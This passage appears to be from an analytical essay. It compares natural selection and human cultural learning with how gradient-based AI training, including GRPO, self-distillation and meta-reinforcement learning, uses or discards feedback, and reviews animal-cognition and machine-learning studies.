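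A faster gain in fitness is not enough to show that the animals learned something useful from feedback that selection could not use. Nolfi and Floreano also report similar gains in experiments where the learned task had no clear connection to the task that determined fitness. In such cases the benefit cannot come from the usefulness of what the animals learned. Learning changes the same networks that selection adjusts, and it may help the search for other reasons.

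Selection can also shape how an individual learns. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers used genes to encode how a simple network adjusts its connections. Each network learned from correct answers in a variety of environments, and selection depended only on its final performance. Workable learning procedures emerged. Because the correct answers differed between environments, the genes could not succeed by storing them and had to encode a way to learn from them.

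A more recent study, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (eLife reviewed preprint, 2026), evolved the initial weights of networks. Each network trained briefly, and its performance afterwards determined whether it contributed to the next generation. After 4,000 generations, the networks still performed badly after this brief training, but they mastered the task quickly when trained somewhat longer. Selection had apparently prepared them to learn the skill without giving them the skill itself.

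The reviewers had substantial reservations. One asked how much of the effect came from selection, and wanted a comparison in which networks trained briefly, received random changes and trained again, with no selection between rounds. This reviewer also thought it implausible that evolution would pass on a complete set of precise weights, which fits the earlier point that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The other reviewer suspected that the results depended heavily on particular settings, including the amount of training per generation and the small number of parents (apparently three), and noted that machine-learning researchers had already published very similar methods. The result is interesting, but it isn't evidence about selection without the comparison the first reviewer wanted.

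### From simulated agents to human history

Batali and Grundy's favourable world is the clearest support for premise 1. Selection acted on their agents' experiences only through the effect of those experiences on fitness, yet it still produced reward networks that made them useful. Selection can therefore determine what a learner does with feedback even when it cannot act directly on the feedback's content.

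The simulations leave open how often this happened in nature, because their results depend heavily on the worlds that programmers choose. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately picked a problem that evolution could hardly solve without learning. They say that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if natural problems usually let selection proceed by small improvements, and that simulations are too simplified to settle whether they do. Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains organs or behaviours that are useless until complete. In a single study, Batali and Grundy found that learning helped in one simulated world but not in two others.

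The simulations also cannot explain why humans in particular gained so much, because nothing in these models distinguishes people from other animals that learn from innate rewards. The agents learn alone, and what they learn disappears when they die. Griffioen and colleagues used a simulation platform that can let agents learn from one another, but they left this out of their experiments. All of these comparisons between learning and evolution therefore omit cultural transmission, which Pope credits with most of the human gain.

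## What humans and other animals show about which feedback mattered

A young chimpanzee learning to crack nuts gets much the same feedback as the toolmaker with her hand axe. It sees where the stone lands, hears whether the shell breaks, feels the blow in its arm and tastes the nut when it succeeds. Natural selection can't use the content of this feedback either, yet chimpanzees have built nothing like science.

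So the feedback cannot be the whole cause of the human lead, but it may still have been necessary. Defenders of premise 2 have to explain what else set humans apart. People might have received better feedback, made better use of it, or kept more of what they learned from it.

### Trial and error with objects

Sensory feedback suits trial and error with tools because an animal can often tell from an error how to correct it. If a stick doesn't reach the fruit, the animal needs a longer stick or has to move closer.

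Young children do about as well as chimpanzees on tasks with physical objects, which is some evidence against the idea that humans owe their lead to learning from objects. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. The children and the chimpanzees averaged 68 percent on these ten, and the orangutans averaged 59 percent. In the only task that required using a tool, pulling in a distant reward with a stick, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23 percent of the children. The children did better than the chimpanzees when they had to make a judgment before touching anything. For example, when a noise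 revealed where a reward was, the children were right 85 percent of the time and the chimpanzees 61 percent.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so they had much more experience than the toddlers. The tasks may also be too coarse to pick up important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Still, the equal scores are evidence against the idea that humans start life with a much greater ability to learn from the sight and feel of objects.

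Adults can also set up observations to answer a question, an ability these tasks did not measure. Everyone has seen things fall, but they fall too fast to time by eye. Galileo rolled balls down a gentle slope, which slowed the motion enough for him to measure it, and found that the distance grew with the square of the time. An ape's eyes would have received as rich a signal, but Galileo had a question, a slope that made the answer visible, and arithmetic, which other people had taught him, to express the answer.

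### Pain, taste and curiosity

A learner also needs some way to tell good results from bad ones, and the number of its descendants would be a very poor guide. In an exchange with critics of his essay, Pope explained that an animal can't measure its reproductive fitness during its life, because fitness depends partly on descendants it will never see. Even the births it does see are rare and come long after many of the actions that led to them. Innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sex, come sooner and more often. Engineers also add earlier, more frequent rewards when they train AI systems, a technique called reward shaping.

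Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and receives one bit of information at the end. If the business fails, the owner can't tell whether to blame the accountant, the location or a new law. Real companies therefore rely on faster internal measures, such as the number of daily users, and bankruptcy eventually removes companies whose measures are misleading. Similarly, death and reproduction give animals a slow but accurate outer signal, while innate rewards give them a faster inner one that can be wrong. For example, a taste for sweetness that helped people find ripe fruit leads them to eat too many sweets.

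Avoiding injury depends heavily on the inner signal of pain. People who cannot feel it burn themselves, walk on broken bones and wear out their joints without noticing. Gwern describes how Paul Brand, a doctor who worked with leprosy patients, tried to replace their lost pain with gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and gave a warning. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the shocks off, did the dangerous thing, and switched them on again. The patients had the information they needed to avoid injury, but it did not reliably change their behaviour because they could choose to ignore it.

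Curiosity is also an innate reward, and it makes animals gather information before they have a use for it. Gwern points out that curiosity would be dangerous without pain, since animals can get many new sensations by injuring themselves.

Other animals have all of these rewards too. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, the apes approached unfamiliar objects and people more readily than the children did, and the bolder apes did better on the physical tasks. So apes probably did not fail to build science because they lacked curiosity. However, people may find social approval much more rewarding than other animals do. If so, the difference should show up in how people and other animals learn from their own kind.

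### Learning from others

The six remaining tasks in that experiment concerned other individuals. The children averaged 74 percent on these, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent. The largest difference came when an experimenter demonstrated the solution to a simple but not obvious problem. The children solved it 86 percent of the time, the chimpanzees 10 percent and the orangutans 7 percent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which appear early and give children access to what their group knows. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

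About half of the gap depends on that one task, which had only three trials. The task is one of three parts averaged to give the social score, and without it the children would have scored 68.5 percent and the chimpanzees 48.5 percent. The apes also had to learn from a human, although Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies using these tasks found no significant difference when another ape replaced the human. Later research has narrowed the gap in other ways. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees take account of what others can see and look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is.

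Herrmann and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation. The children also did better on most of the tasks about physical causes, so humans may specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The researchers also note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs spend their lives responding to human pointing and praise, so sensitivity to social feedback isn't enough to produce science either.

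In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues designed a three-stage puzzle box to test whether animals can build on what they copy. A single demonstration tests only whether they can copy. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further for a better one, and turning a dial released the door completely for the best. Groups of three- and four-year-old children worked for stickers, and groups of chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys worked for carrot, apple and grapes.

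| Species | Number in the group tests | Hours with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Got as far as stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in one year, 18 in the next | 53 | 2 | 0 |

Lack of interest in the reward does not explain the apes' failure. They preferred grapes, and on 29 occasions chimpanzees pushed stalks through the box's smell holes, always aiming for the best food available. Having no one to copy does not fully explain it either. In four further groups, Dean and colleagues trained one female to complete all three stages, but watching her helped the others little. The researcher Kevin Laland said in a podcast, quoted in CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers*, that the one chimpanzee in the main experiment who reached stage 3 did not pass on her solution.

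Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases in which a child gave another spoken instruction, such as which button to push, and 215 in which a child gave away a sticker. Every child who reached stage 3 had copied others' actions more often than not, received instruction or been given a sticker. Seven of the eight children who never completed the first stage had not copied that often or received either kind of help. The apes and monkeys never taught one another or voluntarily gave away their food.

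Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity together make it possible to build on earlier solutions, but their evidence is a correlation. A child who spends longer at the box has more time to solve it, and also more chances to copy others, be told what to do and receive a sticker. They doubt that any third factor could explain why *other* children gave more help to the successful ones, but time at the box might explain it. The chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner raised a different problem in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. The apes were working for food and the children for stickers, and she asked whether the children would have been as easy-going if the reward had been candy.

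The experiment also lacked a comparison with children who worked alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) added one in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* and found that children could reach the final stage without any social support. Teaching may have helped the children in the original study, but a child could discover the solution alone. Reindl and colleagues therefore say that the box does not meet a common definition of cumulative culture, which requires a product that no individual could have invented alone. Young children may not meet that standard even together. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) had children build towers in a chain, each learning from the one before, and the towers did not improve beyond what individual children could build.

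Chimpanzees can sometimes improve on a method they already know. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of opening a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Few switched until the experimenters made the old method much slower. Most then did, and many went on to combine parts of the two methods. Children switch more readily. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) tested 167 children aged three to five in the United States. Most of those who had learned an inefficient method changed to a better one after seeing it.

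Wild animals show signs of accumulation as well. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the work of the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who argues that some chimpanzee techniques, such as digging honey out of underground nests, are local additions to skills the species shares. Nobody saw the additions happen, so Boesch infers them from differences between groups. According to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, other researchers have claimed cumulative culture, or something close to it, in crows, pigeons, baboons and bighorn sheep. The human advantage is therefore probably a large difference of degree, and it appears to involve both discovering solutions and passing them on.

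### Knowledge that outlives the learner

Pope attributes the human lead over other animals almost entirely to the way humans pass on knowledge. He argues that the brains of human ancestors improved steadily for a long time, but that this made little difference while most of what each generation learned was lost when it died. Once culture preserved part of that learning, it could accumulate from one generation to the next.

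A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that each generation discovers an amount *g* of useful knowledge and also inherits a fraction *r* of the knowledge *K* that the previous generation had. Then

next *K* = *r* · *K* + *g*

If *r* is 0, every generation ends up with *g*. If *r* is 0.9, knowledge rises for a while and levels off at 10*g*, and if *r* is 0.99 it levels off at 100*g*. Better transmission raises the ceiling, but as long as some knowledge is lost there is still a ceiling. Knowledge keeps growing only if it also helps people make new discoveries, as arithmetic helped Galileo. If each generation discovers an additional amount *a* · *K*, then

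next *K* = (*r* + *a*) · *K* + *g*

and growth has no limit once *r* + *a* exceeds 1. With *r* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.05, knowledge levels off at 20*g*. If *r* rises to 0.97, knowledge eventually grows by about 2 percent per generation and doubles every 35 generations. A modest improvement in transmission can therefore turn stagnation into lasting growth, much as Pope describes. But raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.12 has exactly the same effect. The growth of human knowledge does not show whether people became better at keeping discoveries or at making them.

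One critic of Pope's essay replied that nobody understands the history of culture well enough to support his account. Death does not erase everything that other animals learn, since their young imitate them and beavers leave dams behind. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey makes a movement and when it sees another monkey make it, which looks like a large share to devote to copying. If animals already had the means to pass on knowledge, it is puzzling that such a large benefit went unused for so long.

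The critic also suggested that the content of culture may have mattered more than the amount. If a 128-bit spell gave anyone who recited it a 50 percent fitness advantage, our ancestors could have been easily able to teach it for a million years before anyone happened to discover it. Fire, symbolic language and trade might have been discoveries of this kind.

Pope can answer the point about imitation fairly easily. In the model, *r* can be well above zero while knowledge still levels off, so chimpanzees can retain some knowledge without accumulating more. Another participant in the discussion similarly replied that animals without symbolic language cannot pass on much general knowledge about the world. The trained chimpanzees' failure to spread the higher stages of the puzzle box fits this. But if language made the difference, the critic has a point, because language is a new way to represent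 knowledge and may have arrived quite suddenly, whereas Pope's account requires only a gradual rise in how much people could pass on.

The critic's most serious argument is that children's talent for learning from others might be a result of culture instead of its original cause. Humans have lived with culture for thousands of generations, and their genes have adapted to it. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody would explain their origin by saying that their wolf ancestors were unusually harmless. This is a problem for evidence from people alive today, including the experiments with children and apes, all of which tested modern children.

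Evidence from orangutans suggests that this kind of adaptation happens. Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than wild Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from others. Forss, Willems and colleagues compared the two species in zoos, under similar living conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems (*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, 2016). We would expect this if selection had favoured better learners where there were more opportunities for social learning, though two species can differ for many other reasons.

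The timing of farming is also hard to explain by a single change in the brain. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people lived without farming for about 96 percent of that time. Slow accumulation or a late invention could explain the delay.

### Judging ideas without new observations

Passing knowledge on preserves mistakes as well as discoveries. Gwern argues that most traditional medicine does not work, even though people handed it down for centuries. Patients often recover on their own, so a useless remedy can appear to succeed. Traditional farming did better because a failed crop is obvious and the causes are simpler. Healers and farmers both had teachers, records or customs to learn from, but only the farmers regularly got feedback that exposed their errors.

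Byrnes thinks that Pope neglects how people choose among ideas, and distinguishes two ways they do it. One is to seek new external evidence, as when a farmer tries two kinds of seed. The other is to judge whether an idea is plausible, coherent and consistent with what is already known. Natural selection works only in the first way. It requires no understanding, but it needs an enormous number of trials.

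Mathematics is his main example of internal judgment. Programs called proof assistants can now check every step of a formal proof, which gives AI systems a reliable external signal to learn from. Human mathematicians built nearly all of modern mathematics without such programs. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how they could do this. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result must therefore have a prime factor that is not on the list. A reader can see that this reasoning holds, although no amount of counting could have established that there are infinitely many primes.

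Byrnes compares this judgment to an internal loss function. A mathematician may feel dissatisfied with an explanation for months, then recognize a better one when they find it. As judgment improves with practice, good ideas become easier to select, and those ideas become material for further thought.

He considers the objection that fields without clear external tests, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made little progress, and thinks it is exaggerated but partly true. Medicine supports the objection, because doctors reasoned about disease for centuries and still believed in harmful treatments. Mathematics may be unusual in that each step of an argument is short enough to check by thought alone. Even so, mathematicians don't rely only on their own judgment, since they correct one another's mistakes and test their ideas on examples.

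Byrnes compares external evidence in the sciences to fuel, and judgment to the engine and steering wheel. Scientists use judgment to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, and some make much more progress than others with the same number of measurements. Judgment may best explain what Galileo contributed beyond watching objects fall. This also weakens premise 2, because the same feedback can be very useful or almost useless depending on who receives it.

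The ape experiments only slightly support the idea that chimpanzees lack this kind of judgment. Children did better when they had to predict a result before acting, and chimpanzees were slow to drop a method that still worked. But none of these experiments followed a learner's judgment over years to see whether it kept improving.

### Causes that came together

The human lead most likely came from a combination of feedback, judgment and accumulation. People learned from feedback when they were wrong, used judgment to work out why, and passed on many of the corrections through culture. Chimpanzees also get feedback and have some ability to learn from others, but they pass on few multi-step solutions. Traditional medicine shows that people can accumulate beliefs for centuries without much improvement when neither evidence nor judgment removes the errors. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable only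 in a weaker form, in which feedback that selection could not use was necessary but not sufficient for the human gain.

How much each part contributed is much harder to determine, because the parts develop together in people. A child who learns to speak can receive instruction, and instruction improves the child's judgment, which makes later instruction more useful. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but testing this would be unethical. Researchers also can't compare histories in which language, teaching and larger brains appeared in different orders, because only one species is known to have built a science.

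Even what caused what is uncertain. Dean and colleagues treat teaching and generosity as sources of cumulative culture, but *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* raises the possibility that teaching is instead one of its consequences. People have more reason to teach once their group knows things that a child is unlikely to discover alone. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) reports some evidence from great apes that culture and intelligence influence each other, with culture favouring the evolution of intelligence and also making individuals smarter during their lives. A small initial advantage in any of these could therefore have strengthened the others, leaving modern humans far ahead in all of them, with little evidence of which came first.

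## What feedback gradient training uses and what it leaves out

Premise 3 is that AI training or deployment has a gap like the one between a toolmaker's experience and her genes. Whether training has such a gap depends on the algorithm, because different algorithms calculate weight changes from different parts of the feedback.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, every token of the text is a prediction target. For a text made of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the loss is

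*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to each token after processing the ones before it. Suppose a text advises striking flint at a shallow angle, and the network gave the word "shallow" a probability of one in eight. With logarithms to base 2, that word adds 3 bits to the loss. Training then pushes up the network's score for "shallow" in that context and pushes down its scores for all other words. So pretraining observes the content of the text directly, one token at a time.

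Much of the text used in pretraining records what people learned from their own feedback, including their mistakes and how they corrected them. If someone writes down a toolmaker's advice to her daughter, pretraining can use all of it, even though the advice never enters the family's genes. Pretraining therefore doesn't have the kind of gap that premise 3 requires. It also gives the model no feedback on its own actions, because the model only predicts existing text.

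### One score for a whole attempt

In reinforcement learning, the model does act. An AI agent working on a programming task writes a command, reads what the computer returns, and writes another. Environment output is the text or data the agent receives during the attempt, such as an error message, a search result or a user's reply. At the end, a checker gives the whole attempt an outcome reward of 1 or 0.

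The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the objective as the average reward over attempts sampled from the model itself. To raise that average, most methods use some version of the policy gradient, which moves the weights in the direction

*A* · Σ ∇ log *p*(*a*ₜ | everything before *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is a token the model wrote, and ∇ log *p* is the change in the weights that would most increase its probability in the same situation. The advantage, *A*, measures how much better the attempt did than expected. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the model attempts each task several times, and *A* is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even the tokens in wasted steps of a successful attempt.

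The sum covers only the tokens that the model wrote. Engineers exclude environment output with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies each token's contribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the model did not choose those tokens, so there is no decision to encourage or discourage. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to write search results as if they were its own choices. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that the model would memorize the contents of the database. In *Tool-Star* (2025), the reward quickly collapsed when the researchers removed the mask while training a small model to use several tools, although earlier experiments with a single tool had given different results.

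Environment output still enters the calculation, because the probability of each *a*ₜ depends on everything before it. Suppose a program crashes with the message that line 73 divides by zero, and the agent adds a check for zero. If the attempt passes, the update makes such a check more probable after a message of that kind. If the message had reported a missing file instead, the update would have made the same check more probable after missing-file messages. But only the reward determines whether the update treats the check as a good response. If the attempt fails because the agent later misnames a file, the update makes the check less probable, even though it was sensible.

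Mutations do not depend at all on what an organism perceived. The mutations in a toolmaker's children are unrelated to where her stones cracked, and selection then acts on the children's whole genomes. Outcome-reward training is an intermediate case. Its updates directly use environment output as context for the model's action, but the outcome is the only signal of whether that action was right.

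### Long chains of thought

Models trained in this way often write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A LessWrong commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this trend revived the comparison with evolution. Pope had argued that for the comparison to hold, a developer would have to build a powerful learner inside the system and let it run unsupervised. The commenter thought very long chains of thought on hard problems more or less met those conditions.

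Another commenter, who had stopped using the evolution analogy because of Pope's essay, replied that training and evolution differ in two ways. Training can update a model on the contents of its chain of thought, while evolution cannot update on what an organism perceives. The model also keeps its weights, including whatever they represent about human values, from one chain of thought to the next, whereas each organism has to start learning from the beginning.

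The first difference is real, because the tokens in a chain of thought are the model's own and all of them enter the policy gradient. But an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so if a chain contains a mistake and still reaches the right answer, training strengthens the mistake along with everything else. To discourage the mistake, the developer has to add something that evaluates the steps. The commenter expected evaluating steps to become impossible in time, as developers replaced written reasoning with internal representations that people cannot read. Gradient descent could still adjust the computation that produces those representations, but checking whether a step was sound would be much harder.

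The commenter also noted that a lifetime could correspond to either one chain or all the chains in a training run. Within one chain, the model may work out something new, but the result lasts only if an update puts it into the weights. Over a whole run, the lasting gains come from the updates, so gradient descent is the learner, as Byrnes argued, and there is no separate inner learner that could outpace it.

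### What a pass or a failure can convey

Suppose an attempt contains 50,000 tokens, 30,000 of them environment output, and has a 25 percent chance of passing. A pass carries log₂ 4, or 2, bits of information, and a failure, which is less surprising, carries about 0.415. On average the result carries

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits

The results of eight independent attempts therefore convey at most 6.5 bits, although the transcripts contain 400,000 tokens. In about one group out of ten, all eight attempts fail (0.75⁸ is roughly 0.1). Every advantage is then zero, so GRPO uses none of the error messages in that group.

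Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) similarly estimates about one bit per episode. In supervised learning, where the model trains on examples of correct text, it estimates an amount proportional to the number of tokens. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Training even the smallest set, 3 million weights for a model with 8 billion, worked as well as training the whole model. This result would be expected if the rewards carried little information, but it does not measure the amount.

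Thinking Machines also applies the estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose training used 5.3 million attempts, which gives at most 5.3 million bits. Each training step used 512 attempts, so it could convey at most 512 bits. That is close to the limit of 600 bits per generation that the formula of Hledík and colleagues gave for selection in a population of 10,000. But the run had 10,400 steps, while at most about 20 human generations have passed since the scientific revolution.

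The average number of bits per episode doesn't show how much information a rare success can provide. In *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' comments on the estimate, Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. By the formula above, the rarer success provides about 20 bits and the more common one 3.3. In the same post, Susan Zhang says that the limit comes from using a single score, and that rewards for intermediate steps would raise it.

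The count also covers only the reward, but the update depends on the environment output too. If each token of that output carried one bit that the model could not predict, one attempt's output would carry 30,000 bits, about 37,000 times as much as the result. The update can reflect some of this detail, but the reward does very little to separate the useful parts from the accidental ones. Over many attempts, useful responses tend to appear in successes more often than accidental ones do, which is how training eventually separates them.

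The number of bits in the feedback does not measure how much the feedback improves the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It proposes that this happens because the reward's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental details of wording. The essay adds that this works only when pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour.

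### Using the content of the feedback

Researchers have developed several ways to use the explanation of a failure as well as the score. One is self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let a model attempt a task and collected the resulting error message. They then put the message in the model's prompt and recalculated the probability of each token in the original attempt. The advantage of a token is

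log [*p*(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / *p*(token | task, earlier tokens)]

In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback tells it to leave out *n*. The mistake is the "+ 1" that extends the list to *n*. If the feedback lowers the probability of those characters from 0.8 to 0.1, their advantage is about −2.1, while tokens the feedback does not affect have an advantage near zero. The content of the feedback determines which tokens training encourages, so training observes that content directly in a stronger sense than GRPO does.

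On 131 competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8 percent accuracy with this method and 41.2 percent with GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. Error messages don't account for the whole gain, because the method also used the outcome score to identify correct solutions from the model's other attempts and showed them to the teacher. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9 percent with environment output alone, 42.6 percent with the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3 percent with both.

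The method also requires a model that can diagnose its mistakes. Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains over GRPO were larger in larger models, and that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with the method than with GRPO.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether a model could learn from written critiques and then do without them. An 8-billion-parameter model answered a question, received a critique from a model with 235 billion parameters, and tried again. They compared four kinds of training:

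- GRPO on first answers, with no critiques.
- GRPO on both answers, with the critique as context for the second.
- Self-distillation, which trained the model to give its revised answer on the first try.
- GRPO on both answers plus critique prediction, which trained the model to predict what the critique would be.

The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct after training, when no critique was available.

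| Task | No critiques | Critiques as context | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Critiques given only as context did not improve the model's first answers on three of the four tasks. Training had rewarded the model for responding well to a critique, which is a different skill from answering well without one. Critiques clearly improved first answers on the fourth task, Binary Matrix, so context alone is sometimes enough.

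The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the model's answer was correct. But the critic was about 30 times larger than the learner, so some of the gain may have come from the critic's greater knowledge. The much smaller gains in mathematics suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

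A user's next message can also serve as feedback. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a model's weights while people are using it. After each action, a judge model reads the reply from the user or tool and votes on whether the action was good, bad or neutral. If a user complains that the model should have checked a file first, the judge also turns the complaint into a short hint, which self-distillation uses to correct individual tokens. Many replies, such as a thank-you, contain a verdict but no correction, so the system trains on both the ratings and the hints.

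In tests with simulated users, the model adapted to individual preferences within about 10 sessions. Real people may be less consistent or may complain about things that were not the model's fault. Still, the method shows that a user's correction of a chatbot goes unobserved only if the developer does not collect it or train on it.

### Predicting environment output

Another approach removes the mask and trains the model to predict what the environment will return. Failed attempts are useful for this too, because a command produces a real result whether or not the task succeeds, so *Seer* (2026) uses tool outputs from failed research attempts.

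Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tried this during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded attempts before reinforcement learning begins. Their loss is

*L* = −(Σ log *p*(action tokens) + λ · Σ log *p*(output tokens)) / (number of action tokens + λ · number of output tokens)

Setting λ to 0 gives the standard method, which masks environment output, and setting it to 1 weights every token equally. About 45 percent of the tokens in the data were environment output.

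The two methods performed similarly at first. After the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict outputs solved 7.2 percent of a set of difficult terminal tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6 percent for the standard method. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard method did better on a single attempt (12.3 percent against 11.0), but training to predict outputs did better with 16 attempts at each task (27.0 percent against 23.6). The standard method also left models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before fine-tuning, so masking feedback can erode knowledge gained in pretraining.

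*ECHO* (2026) adds a prediction loss during reinforcement learning, so the model learns from the results of its own commands. This has had mixed results. *Model What Matters* (2026) found that predicting everything the environment returned sometimes worked less well than ordinary reinforcement learning. One reason may be that much of the output is useless to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives identification numbers and random strings as examples. Learning to predict these does not help a model choose what to do next. *Model What Matters* therefore trains the model to predict only the parts of the output that bear on later decisions, and reports more consistent gains.

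More seriously, improvements may not come from the content of the feedback at all. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, rewarded a model for predicting what would happen next in a text-based game about household tasks. In one comparison, they scored its predictions against real observations taken from the wrong moments. In another, they replaced the reward with a coin flip. The table gives the results as percentages.

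| Reward during training | Tasks solved, with a list of possible actions | Tasks solved, without a list | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| Match with the true observation | 37.3 | 9.0 | 57.0 |
| Match with a wrong observation | 34.6 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| Coin flip | 30.4 | 14.3 | 52.8 |

With a list of actions, wrong observations produced about 89 percent of the gain from true ones, and coin flips produced 73 percent. Without a list, both produced larger gains than true observations. Models in all the trained groups considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, which may explain much of the improvement.

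The success of the coin flips is surprising because random rewards should cancel out on average in the simple policy-gradient formula. Practical training adds other steps, such as limits on how far an update can move the model, and these may favour some behaviours even when the reward is random. Nolfi and Floreano described a similar problem in simulated animals that sometimes evolved faster when learning a task unrelated to their fitness.

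Che and colleagues used prediction mainly as a reward, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained directly on the output tokens, so these results do not refute theirs. But they do show that a performance gain is weak evidence that a model learned from the content of its feedback, unless the experiment also trains a model with the wrong content. The correctness-only test by Song and colleagues is stronger evidence of such learning, because the advantage shrank when the content of the critiques was removed.

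### Rewarding the ability to learn

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task starts afresh. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model up to three attempts in a row. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and its next attempt began with that reflection and a record of the earlier attempts. Its weights did not change between attempts, so any improvement had to come from in-context learning.

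The training credited actions in early attempts with part of the reward from later ones:

credit in attempt *n* = reward in attempt *n* + 0.6 · reward in attempt *n* + 1 + 0.6² · reward in attempt *n* + 2

For example, suppose the model loses two games of MineSweeper and wins the third, for a reward of 1. Before a further discount within each game, its actions earn credits of 0.36 in the first game, 0.6 in the second and 1 in the third. So a click that loses the first game but reveals where a mine is can earn credit, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give that game a reward of zero. Training also credits each written reflection with the reward from the next attempt.

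Jiang and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update. The model had only 4 billion parameters and the tasks were narrow, so the results do not show how much a larger model would gain in open-ended work.

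Of all these methods, this one comes closest to selection acting on learners. It resembles Chalmers's simulation, in which networks inherited a way to learn instead of the answers. *MAGE* (2026) does something similar with language models. A model plays a series of episodes against the same opponent, keeps notes on them, and receives a reward based on the last episode. The notes disappear from its context when the series ends, but its weights keep the changes that made it better at learning from such notes.

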